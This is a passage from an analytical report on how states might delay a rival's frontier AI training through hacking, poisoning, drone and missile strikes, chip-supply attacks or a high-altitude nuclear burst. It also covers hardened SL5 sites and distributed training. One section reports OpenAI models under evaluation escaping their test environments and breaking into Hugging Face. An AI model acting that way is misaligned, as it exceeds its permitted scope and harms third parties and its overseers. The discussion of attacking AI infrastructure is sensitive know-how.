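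A state could also act through equipment suppliers. It would still be acting alone if it ordered one of its own companies to tamper with equipment or secretly broke into a foreign supplier, since it would need nobody's agreement. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote Simeon Gilding, who once led offensive cyber missions for Australia's signals intelligence agency. His team asked what it could do to a telephone network if it could direct the network's 5G equipment supplier. The team concluded that it could do a great deal without anyone noticing, and that by the time anyone did, it would be "too late to reverse billions of dollars' worth of investment".

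Gilding was talking about telephone networks, but AI data centres also depend on long supply chains. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, urges the American government to map these supply chains and discourage operators from buying Chinese components, to reduce the risk of theft and sabotage. A state that supplies none of its rival's components would have to infiltrate someone else's factory to sabotage them.

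Companies that supply software and data are easier to reach. According to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a wave of attacks in 2026 put backdoors into AI developers' computers, and Google linked one of the largest to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hackers who can copy a supplier's data might also be able to change it. The Mercor hackers wanted money, and the newsletter mentions no damage to anyone's training run.

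### What happens after discovery

A break-in usually works only until the victim understands it. The victim can then close the route the intruder used, search for similar ones, and change its passwords and keys. It might also move its training into a high-security data centre. The attacker then needs a new weakness for the next attempt. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that cyberattacks alone may not prevent AI development, because a developer can move its training to other sites. An attacker who wants months of delay would need a stock of separate weaknesses at several sites, and would use them up as the attacks continued.

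Repairs can be slow even when the victim knows what is wrong. Anthropic used one of its models to search more than 1,000 open-source software projects, and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May 2026 the maintainers had fixed 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. AI developers also build on open-source software, but a rich company under attack would be unlikely to wait for a volunteer to repair its systems.

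In the other reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that a capable state can get in, and they expect military cyber commands to prepare such attacks routinely. Fixing the weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer in a race would rather spend on its models. This is a fair point, and it means even a failed attack can slow a project a little. But the developer does most of that work only once, and afterwards the attacker faces a better-defended target.

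Discovery can also help the attacker, because a developer that finds signs of tampering has reason to distrust everything the intruder might have touched. It has to work out which checkpoints are clean, and it may never be certain. The poisoning experiment makes this worry reasonable, since 250 poisoned documents are very hard to find among billions. The developer could spend weeks on checks, retrain from an early checkpoint, or start again.

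Developers do sometimes stop because of their own doubts. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, longer than the delay 160 crashes would have caused, but the company chose to pause. More cautious owners wait longer, and an owner racing ahead despite warnings is the least likely to wait. It may also decide that a model which passes its tests is good enough. Making developers distrust their models therefore works best on the cautious ones, which an attacker has the least reason to fear.

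If the attacker fears that the rival will lose control of its model, hidden tampering could also cause the accident the attacker wanted to prevent, by making the model less predictable without making it much less capable.

### AI on both sides in 2026

AI models have become much better at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models expert-level hacking exercises that none could complete before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at 73 per cent of them. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

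Such exercises test single skills, whereas a real attack needs many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. In results from May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the best closed ones on the ranges. A state without a leading AI company may therefore get similar tools before long.

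The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI acknowledges that the networks have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An attacker trying to spoil a real training run over several weeks would face defenders, defensive software and consequences for setting off alarms, and would spend most of their effort avoiding detection.

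The same abilities also help defenders. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in how a test version of their research platform was set up, then fixed those that were real. Opinions differ on whether attackers or defenders gain more. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit in the near term, because AI speeds up the main stages of an attack and makes advanced attacks easier. The think tank CNAS (2025) considers the net effect undecided. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders.

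The defender of a training run has an advantage. It is by assumption a leading AI developer, so it probably has hacking models at least as good as the attacker's, and the chips to run thousands of copies on its own code. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that projects that let AI systems fix their bugs on this scale might eventually withstand attacks by even a determined state. No project has reached that level yet, and a recent incident at OpenAI shows how far short of it a leading developer can fall.

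In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole passwords and keys, and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. They carried out many thousands of separate actions. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its models, which it had been evaluating at the time. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

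AI also sped up the defence. Hugging Face's monitoring system used a language model to distinguish the attack from routine activity. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The safety filters on the commercial models that the company tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, so it ran a downloadable Chinese model on its own machines. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its passwords and keys. The agents had reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public.

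The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that AI agents can get into a real company than the cyber ranges are, because the agents got past working defences. It provides little evidence about stopping a training run, because Hugging Face was hosting other people's files and the agents had no long computation to disrupt. The ranges contain no training run either. To learn what a cyberattack could do to a training run, researchers would have to attack a cluster in the middle of a long job, with checkpoints in protected storage and engineers trying to recover, and count the days lost.

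The history of cyberwar gives little reason to expect cyberattacks to stop many training runs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wars involving the states with the best hackers, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, and that severely damaging a chosen target seems especially hard. They find this reassuring but also dangerous, because if AI projects become too secure for hackers and human agents, a state determined to stop one will have only missiles left to use.

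## How much delay would destroying data centres buy?

A state that cannot stop a training run with hackers or human agents may consider bombing the data centre. Bombs can wreck the building, its power supply and its chips, but checkpoints stored elsewhere survive, and the people who know how to continue the work usually do too. The delay depends on how quickly the owner can repair the site, move the work or buy new chips. Nobody had wartime experience of this until 2026.

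### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power to other organisations. It divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, reports that the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had spread their work over several zones had prepared to lose only one at a time, so their precautions failed.

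Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) reports that fires, flooding from the fire-suppression systems and mechanical failures in the cooling added to the damage from the explosions. More than 109 cloud services in the UAE region failed or slowed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain, Triggers Power Disruption*. The outage also affected several large banks and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Drones hit the Bahrain region again in late March, and a further strike followed in early April.

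After the April strike, AWS expected repairs to take several months. In mid-September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones and was still working on the other two. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline by then. The latest account, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (26 October 2026), reports that AWS still had not restored access in Bahrain or parts of the UAE almost eight months after the first attack. AWS promised more news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for reopening either.

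Eight months is a poor guide to how fast a determined owner could repair a site. Amazon had the money for repairs, since it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but replacement chips were scarce and renewed fighting could have destroyed the repairs at any time. Amazon also had less need to hurry, because most of its affected customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

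### Why a training run would fare differently

Banks and delivery apps need up-to-date records and must answer customers within seconds. Some of Amazon's Gulf customers also could not move to a working region because the law required them to keep their data in the country. A training run can pause for a week without any customer noticing. Its essential records are the code, training data and checkpoints, which the developer can copy to another site in advance. A careful developer would therefore lose very little data if the building were destroyed.

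It would have more trouble finding room for the job. A bank's software may fit on spare servers in Frankfurt, but a run like Grok 4's needs the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips with fast links between them, and few sites have that many. A developer with a second large cluster could move the run there and push out experiments or customers. Without one, it would have to rent a cluster, spread the run over smaller sites or wait for repairs. For a single run, then,

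delay = training time since the last off-site checkpoint + the shorter of repair time and moving time

Suppose a developer copies checkpoints to another site every day and needs three weeks to clear and set up a second cluster. An attack would then delay the run by about 22 days at most, even if the bombed site never reopens. If the second cluster has half as many chips, the rest of the run also takes twice as long. A developer with no other cluster would lose more than eight months if repairs were as slow as Amazon's.

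### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

A second series of attacks hit machines that train AI models. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that develops its own language models. The strikes, in the Ryazan, Kaluga and Vladimir regions, forced two of the centres to shut down completely (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). The Ryazan site housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses for AI. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Kaluga strike a "tit-for-tat response" after Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026). Ukraine did not present the attacks as an attempt to stop a dangerous model.

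Experts expected the restoration to take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Yandex's cloud business recovered much faster, restoring its key services by 23 October and declaring normal operation from 19 November, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) adds that engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months.

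Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. It blamed the permanent loss of the other 2.84 per cent on wrecked equipment and customers who had kept no backups on its platform (company statement, reported in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026).

Yandex achieved this by moving the work to other buildings, not by repairing three bombed ones in six weeks. That probably explains most of the difference from the experts' forecasts. Yandex had surviving sites in the same country and an agreement that let customers move to other cloud providers. Millions of Russians also relied on it for payments, taxis and maps. After the second strike, Maryana Lazaricheva, an analyst at T-Investments, said that Yandex could shift some of the load to its other data centres, but would lose that option if the attacks continued.

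Accounts of the supercomputers conflict. On 26 October, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company said they would continue training language models once back online.

UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, which relays an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, gives a much bleaker account. It says the cooling system, which blew outside air over the servers, carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing damaged Nvidia A100 chips could take years because of sanctions. Yandex has an interest in understating the damage, while a Ukrainian news site has an interest in exaggerating it.

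Even if Yandex is right, the machines were still idle 18 days after the first strike. If T-invariant is right, a few small drones disabled far more hardware than they hit. Smoke might do less harm in the largest new clusters, which cool their chips with liquid in pipes, but a broken cooling plant would also stop them. Moving a frontier cluster would be much harder too. The A100 dates from 2020, and a Yandex supercomputer is tiny compared with a site that has hundreds of thousands of newer chips and its own power station.

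### How quickly new chips replace the old

A rival country's compute grows so fast that today's stock is a small part of what it will soon own. This limits how long an attacker could delay the country's AI projects as a whole by destroying most of its compute at once.

If the rival's stock of compute starts at 1 and triples every year, it will be 3ᵗ after *t* years. An attack that destroys 90 per cent of the initial stock reduces this to 3ᵗ − 0.9, assuming later chips still arrive on schedule. The rival would return to its original level when 3ᵗ = 1.9, after about seven months. It would reach ten times that level when 3ᵗ = 10.9 instead of 10, a delay of about one month.

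If the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of everything the rival adds later, the rival always has a tenth of what it would have had, or 0.1 × 3ᵗ. To make up a factor of ten it needs

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

and every milestone slips by that amount.

An attack on chip factories would leave existing chips intact but prevent most new ones from arriving. If 90 per cent of new chips never arrive, the rival's compute is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3ᵗ. The table gives the delay in reaching different levels of compute in each case.

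| Compute the rival needs | 90% of today's chips destroyed once | 90% of new chips lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| as much as today | 7 months | none | 25 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 5 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 3 times as much | 3 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 10 times as much | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |

A single attack on existing chips works best against a rival that already has about as many as it needs, while cutting off new chips works best against one that still needs many more. Slower growth makes every attack more effective. If compute only doubles each year, the rival takes 11 months to regain its old level after a single attack and reaches ten times that level six weeks late. At that growth rate, losing 90 per cent of both old and new chips delays it by 3.3 years.

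These figures assume that the attacker can destroy 90 per cent of the chips, and that factories, builders and investors otherwise carry on as before.

### Simulated strikes on the United States and China

A 2026 simulation replaces the round numbers with forecasts for the two countries. It sets a milestone in effective compute, such as the amount a project would need for superintelligence, and compares when the attacked country would reach it with and without the attack. Its inputs are a forecast of the world's compute, Epoch AI's data on how that compute is split among countries and sites, and a model of how software research speeds up with more chips. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the simulation assumes that importing chips, smuggling them and using them abroad all become harder.

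In the minimal scenarios, the attacker destroys either the largest data centres or the factories that supply them. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing compute causes little delay, for the reason the table shows. The maximum delay from destroying the factories is nearly ten times as long, but this works only while the rival has yet to buy most of its chips.

The medium scenario combines the two. Its maximum delay is not much longer than the factory attack's, but the combined attack remains effective later because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of existing compute, wrecks the factories, and then destroys 90 per cent of the compute that comes online each month. This causes the longest delays but amounts to an air war with no planned end.

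The simulation's summary gives a delay of roughly one to five years, while its detailed results show at most three years in any scenario where the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. The two figures are compatible because the delay depends heavily on when the attack happens. An early attack on the factories removes chips that the rival has not yet received. A year before superintelligence, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs, and its algorithms are improving so fast that it needs fewer and fewer. The longest delays therefore probably come from attacks made years in advance, when a government would have the least evidence that a project was dangerous.

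The simulation's conservative estimate is that even a delay of a few years would require strikes on several dozen data centres and factories. A single campus may have several halls and power connections that the attacker might have to hit separately. The number of targets could well be higher, because more than half of the world's AI compute is outside the sites that Epoch AI tracks, much of it probably in buildings that are harder to find. Compute may become more concentrated as companies build larger sites, but destroying 90 per cent of a country's compute would take very good intelligence and a great many missiles.

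The task would be harder for China, which would have to hit more targets across an ocean with armed forces less able to operate far from home. The United States could reach Chinese sites more easily, but it would still be bombing the mainland of a nuclear power.

### Chip factories and other bottlenecks

Chip factories are tempting targets because perhaps only ten in the world make or package the most advanced AI chips. In the simulation, destroying them would remove an estimated 90 per cent or more of new compute for years. The simulated attack hits only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Chinese competitor SMIC, not the Dutch and Korean companies that supply machines and memory.

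A state that attacked a rival's chip supply could also damage its own. Most American AI chips come from TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan. To cut off the United States, China would have to attack the island, and it would lose chips that its own companies buy, smuggle or rent. If the United States bombed TSMC to keep those chips from China, it would cripple its own developers. An American attack on SMIC would reduce only China's supply, but Chinese companies could still use foreign chips, so the United States would also need export controls. Phones, cars and weapons depend on many of the same factories, so the damage would spread well beyond AI.

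Destroying chip factories would also have little immediate effect on a project that is nearly finished. If a developer already has all the chips for its final run, the loss of every chip factory on Earth would not delay that run, though it would make broken chips harder to replace and the next, larger run much harder to prepare.

An attacker could make several things scarce besides chips. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026), at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, model how a country gains independent control over AI and how an adversary might take it away. They add up cabinets of chips into data centres, and data centres into national computing power. Growth at each level needs chips, electricity and water, and new AI models also need data and skilled staff. A country tries to obtain more of whatever is scarce, while its adversary tries to make it scarcer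 by using force, hacking, applying economic pressure or encouraging local opposition to new power lines.

Clancy and Naugle's model consists of diagrams of cause and effect. It does not estimate how long any attack would delay a project, though they plan to add numbers later. The model is useful because it includes time lags. A new power connection, a trained engineer and a shipment of chips take different times to arrive, and a data centre cannot run until the slowest of them arrives.

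Suppose replacement chips take six months, a new building 18 months and a large transformer two years. If the owner orders everything at once, the site reopens after two years, so destroying the transformer alone would close it for as long as destroying everything. But the owner could move intact chips to wherever there is spare power, as Yandex says it is doing with its supercomputers. An attacker who wants a long delay would have to destroy the chips as well, or damage the power supply so widely that no other site could run them.

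### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

A government under attack could also seize the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI developer. In the simulation, the government hands over 90 per cent of the surviving compute and of all compute added later, and the developer stops serving customers, which had used 37 per cent of its most advanced chips. This nearly cancels the delay from the medium scenario. After some of the weaker attacks, the leading project has more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime.

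Suppose, for example, that the leading developer has a quarter of its country's compute (an invented figure) and uses 63 per cent of it for research. Its research then runs on about 16 per cent of the national total. An attack destroys 80 per cent of the country's compute, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the rest. The developer now has 18 per cent of the original total and uses all of it for research, so its research has slightly more compute than before. The attack would have to destroy more than about 82 per cent of the country's compute to leave the developer's research with less. If it destroyed 90 per cent, the developer would have 9 per cent of the original total, and its research would lose a little over 40 per cent of its compute.

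A real takeover would go less smoothly. The surviving chips would be of different types and scattered over many sites not designed to work together, so they would suit small experiments better than one giant run. Companies, hospitals and government offices would lose computing they relied on. The government could also have pooled its chips without being attacked, and if it had already done so, a takeover after an attack would gain it nothing more. But most governments would probably find pooling hard to justify in peacetime, and an air raid would remove much of the resistance. A limited attack, or a blockade of Taiwan meant only to slow American AI, might therefore speed up the project the attacker feared most.

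### Better algorithms

Bombs cannot destroy methods researchers have already discovered, so a project can make up for some of its lost hardware with better software. How much this shortens the delay depends on whether the software can keep improving without the hardware.

The delay from destroying data centres depends on how much algorithmic progress slows as a result. Suppose physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A project that needs 100 times today's effective compute would get there in 2.1 years. If an attacker destroys 90 per cent of all existing and future chips, the project is delayed by one year when algorithms keep improving at the old rate, by 2.1 years when their yearly gain falls from a factor of 3 to about 1.7, and by 4.2 years when they stop improving.

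The simulation takes a middle position by assuming that extra compute speeds up software research, but with diminishing returns. There is evidence that software research depends heavily on compute. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of research compute, and researchers who can't run experiments learn more slowly. But DeepSeek's success with its R1 model suggests that a capable team can find ways to use much less compute when chips are scarce, and a developer that had just lost most of its hardware would have a strong reason to look for them.

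The simulation also assumes that an improvement found at one scale is equally valuable at every scale. If some methods help only in very large runs, a project with few chips would benefit less from them, and the delay would be longer. Automated research could shorten the delay, because thousands of AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly enough to make up for a large loss of chips. But those AI researchers also run on chips, so an attack would reduce their number. Most of the simulated delay near the end depends on the balance between these effects, and nobody has observed automated research at full scale.

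### Whether the owner would rebuild

All of these estimates assume that the rival keeps building as fast as before the attack, but private investors may not want to fund that. If fear of another attack halved the number of chips the rival added afterwards, a single attack on 90 per cent of today's stock would set the rival back eight months, instead of one, in reaching ten times today's level.

The Gulf offers some early evidence of how investors respond to strikes. Construction on AI projects worth more than $100 billion has generally continued since the strikes there, according to EnterpriseAM, even though insurance has become much more expensive and Iran has renewed its threats. Supply problems have delayed some of the work. Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, considered the Middle East one of the strongest data centre markets at the start of the year but now prefers to "wait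 and see".

OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt campus in the UAE. More than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Emirati officials are considering building data centres underground and spreading the campus across the country.

Amazon and OpenAI can build elsewhere, so their caution in the Gulf is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do at home. A government that believed AI would decide its survival could pay for new sites itself, insure them and surround them with air defences. Yandex recovered quickly during a war, but it was restoring services that people used every day, which is easier to justify than rebuilding an experimental project. A government would probably attack only if it thought its rival was close to superintelligence, so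 it should expect the rival to value the project highly too.

An attack might also turn voters against a programme that had brought missiles to their towns, or push leaders to accept talks they had refused. The project could then end for good, but that decision would rest with the rival's leaders, and an attacker cannot count on it. If they rebuilt, they would probably disperse the new project and put it under military control.

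### A nuclear burst at high altitude

The most extreme way to disable a country's data centres would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the country. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and these give off a short, intense electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can overload transformers. When the United States tested a weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962, street lights failed in Hawaii, roughly 1,450 kilometres away.

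In a 2025 study, the RAND Corporation considered using this option, an internet shutdown or specialised AI programs to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. RAND doubted that any of the three would be reliable. A rival's project is an easier target than an AI with copies on every continent, because one burst could cover the region where the rival's data centres stand.

But the effects of a burst cannot be confined to data centres. A burst at a height of 400 kilometres has a direct line to everything within about 2,200 kilometres, enough to cover most of the mainland United States and large parts of Canada and Mexico. The effect on the chips is uncertain and depends heavily on whether the operator has installed shielding. Metal cabinets give some protection, but long cables can carry the pulse indoors. Checkpoints on disconnected drives and copies in other countries would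 probably survive.

An attack on the power grid would probably cause the longest delay. Large transformers are often made to order, so a country that lost many at once could wait years for replacements. That might hold up AI development for longer than any bombing campaign, but it would also cut off electricity to hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses. The attack would begin with the launch of a nuclear missile, and the rival would have only minutes to guess whether more were coming.

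## Do hardened sites and distributed training put a project out of reach?

An owner that expects an attack can turn its data centre into a hardened site, built to withstand intrusion, sabotage or bombing, or it can use distributed training, which spreads one run over several distant sites. Doing both is difficult because secrets are easiest to protect from spies when they all stay in one building, but a run is hardest to bomb when it doesn't depend on any single building.

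### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sets out the usual scale for the security of AI developers. Each of its five levels should keep out a stronger attacker than the one before. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 skilled individuals looking for an easy victim, SL3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL4 the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. SL5 should withstand even those agencies' top-priority operations.

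*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for SL5, written with help from security staff at several AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to spend, and methods years ahead of anything public. It also assumes that the developer is about to automate its own AI research, which gives other states a strong reason to steal its work or stop it.

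Their design puts "weight enclaves", the only machines allowed to hold the weights of the most capable models, inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building, and engineers must test and sign all code before it runs there. Shielding prevents stray radio signals from leaking secrets, and nobody works alone near the machines. A physical limit on outgoing data slows any thief who gets past the other defenses. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits a second, sending out a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take more than 18 days.

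A foreign hacker could not just log in to such a site, and would need a recruited employee, a doctored component or poisoned training data. The draft requires staff to screen all outside data, but acknowledges that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. Today's chips are not secure enough either, and better ones will take years to design. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the memory protection depends on the host computer's processor, and chip makers do not promise that their protections will survive a physical attack.

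Cutting a project off from outside networks also prevents remote spying. A rival that had tracked the project through stolen test results would have to rely on human agents, and would know less about whether the project was dangerous enough to attack.

Developers are still far from this standard. IAPS says AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, is an early attempt to list the gaps. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Developers would have to plan the buildings and order the hardware years before that decision.

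Companies have little reason to pay for this on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It argues that only a government has the powers SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. The first SL5 training run will therefore probably have state support.

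### Why training is harder to isolate than inference

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, is much easier to seal off than training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a dedicated SL5 facility that could be built with proven technology. The design splits the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components meet their specifications.

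A hardened site must have few connections, fixed software and restricted access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, but accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for many other uses. A finished model can run under them because its weights stay the same, its software rarely has to change, and the questions and answers are tiny compared with the model.

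Training needs far more traffic in and out. The run takes in an enormous amount of outside data, any of which may be poisoned. Engineers change the code when something goes wrong, and the SL5 draft requires testing before each change to code that touches the weights. A run can restart after a chip breaks without new code, but a software bug needs a fix, and thousands of chips may sit idle until someone approves it. Checkpoints also have to leave the building to survive its destruction. The SL5 draft allows them to leave on encrypted drives, which someone has to carry.

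Researchers also need freedom to experiment, so Thiergart and colleagues would let AI systems run experiments on a less restricted part of the isolated network, outside the enclaves. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves valuable research less protected than it would be inside them.

A secure inference centre would protect a dangerous model mainly after training had finished, when it was too late to stop the run. It could also help earlier, because running thousands of copies of an AI researcher is a form of inference. A state could shelter part of an automated research programme in such buildings, provided the AI researchers could work with few connections and software that seldom changed.

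### Burial

Signed code and radio shielding do not protect against missiles. An owner that fears bombing can put its computers under rock, as some states have done with uranium enrichment plants.

Commercial underground data centres already exist. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes one about 30 metres below Stockholm, in a civil defence shelter from 1943, and another in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania with a single entrance road. Most such projects reuse a cave, mine or shelter because digging a new one is expensive. The owner then has to accept the existing site's size and location.

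Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* quotes a price of more than $2,000 per square foot for a data centre in a nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States, twice the cost of building on the surface. The figure excludes energy and cooling and comes from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker property business. If ten megawatts of computing fits into 2,000 square metres, as in the satellite study described earlier, a gigawatt needs 200,000 square metres. At Hall's price, a bunker that size would cost about $4.3 billion, about $2.2 billion more than a surface building. Google's 237-megawatt Omaha site cost an estimated $9 billion, so a gigawatt at the same rate would cost about $38 billion, and burial would add around 6 per cent. A cavern that large could cost far more per square metre than Hall's bunkers, but a government that thought its survival was at stake could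 probably pay several times as much.

Lost time is harder to make up. Suppose excavation adds a year to construction. The capacity of the largest site has been doubling about every seven months, so a cavern planned to match the leading surface site would open when the leading site had more than three times its capacity.

Heat is a further difficulty, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into it and rock carries it away slowly. Removing a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C requires pumping about 24 tonnes a second. The water must then release its heat into the air, a river or the sea. The pipes, towers and pumping stations would be on the surface, where satellites could see them and missiles could hit them.

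Burying a data centre's chips would leave most of its power supply exposed. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that data centres depend on local power, water and communications, all of which an enemy can attack. One proposed campus in Utah would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Even if its owner buried every chip, an attacker could shut the campus down by hitting the pipeline, the power station or the lines between them, or by blocking the tunnel entrances.

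Burial still helps the owner a lot, because the chips survive. An attack then delays training until the owner restores power and cooling or moves the chips to another site, whichever is faster. Spare transformers stored underground could shorten the delay. To keep the site closed, an attacker would have to hit the surface equipment repeatedly.

According to Data Center Dynamics, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advocates MAIM, advises states to build data centres in remote places so that an attack would harm fewer bystanders. This would also remove one of an attacker's reasons to hesitate.

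### Air defence

In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, doubts that anyone would insure a $20 billion data centre in the Middle East when a $5,000 drone could knock it out. The comparison exaggerates what one small drone can do to a large campus, but the price gap does make air defence difficult, because the defender has to stop nearly everything while the attacker can keep adding cheap drones.

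If the defences shoot down nine drones in ten, an attacker that sends 50 can expect five to get through, and the chance that at least one does is 99.5 per cent. Those 50 drones would cost $250,000 at Dominguez's price. If the defences stop 99 in 100, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 40 per cent. The owner of a $20 billion site has good reason to pay for that improvement. But launchers that protect a data centre cannot protect an air base or a city at the same time, and a government with dozens of sites would have to choose which ones to defend.

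Distance may protect the largest projects better than interceptors do. According to the Modern War Institute article, most American and Chinese data centres will probably stay within their owners' borders, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them. Cheap drones cannot cross the Pacific, so an attacker would have to launch them from nearby or use long-range missiles, which are expensive and much more likely to start a war.

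### How distributed training works

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes big companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. A government trying to protect its leading project would be more like the big companies, because it could choose the sites and lay fast cables between them.

Ordinary training across several sites keeps them in lockstep.

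1. Every site holds a full copy of the model and takes its share of the next batch of data.
2. It calculates how the weights should change to reduce the error on that share.
3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every site applies the average, so all the copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

A slow cable or a broken machine at one site holds up all the others, because no site can start the next training step without the average of every site's updates.

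In 2023, Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that needs much less communication.

1. All the sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for many steps, perhaps 500.
3. It subtracts the starting weights from its current ones to find out how far it has moved.
4. The sites average these movements, and a second procedure uses the average to update the shared weights. Every site then starts again from the result.

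The second procedure also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates, and this produced much better models than plain averaging. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send each other one five-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged after every step.

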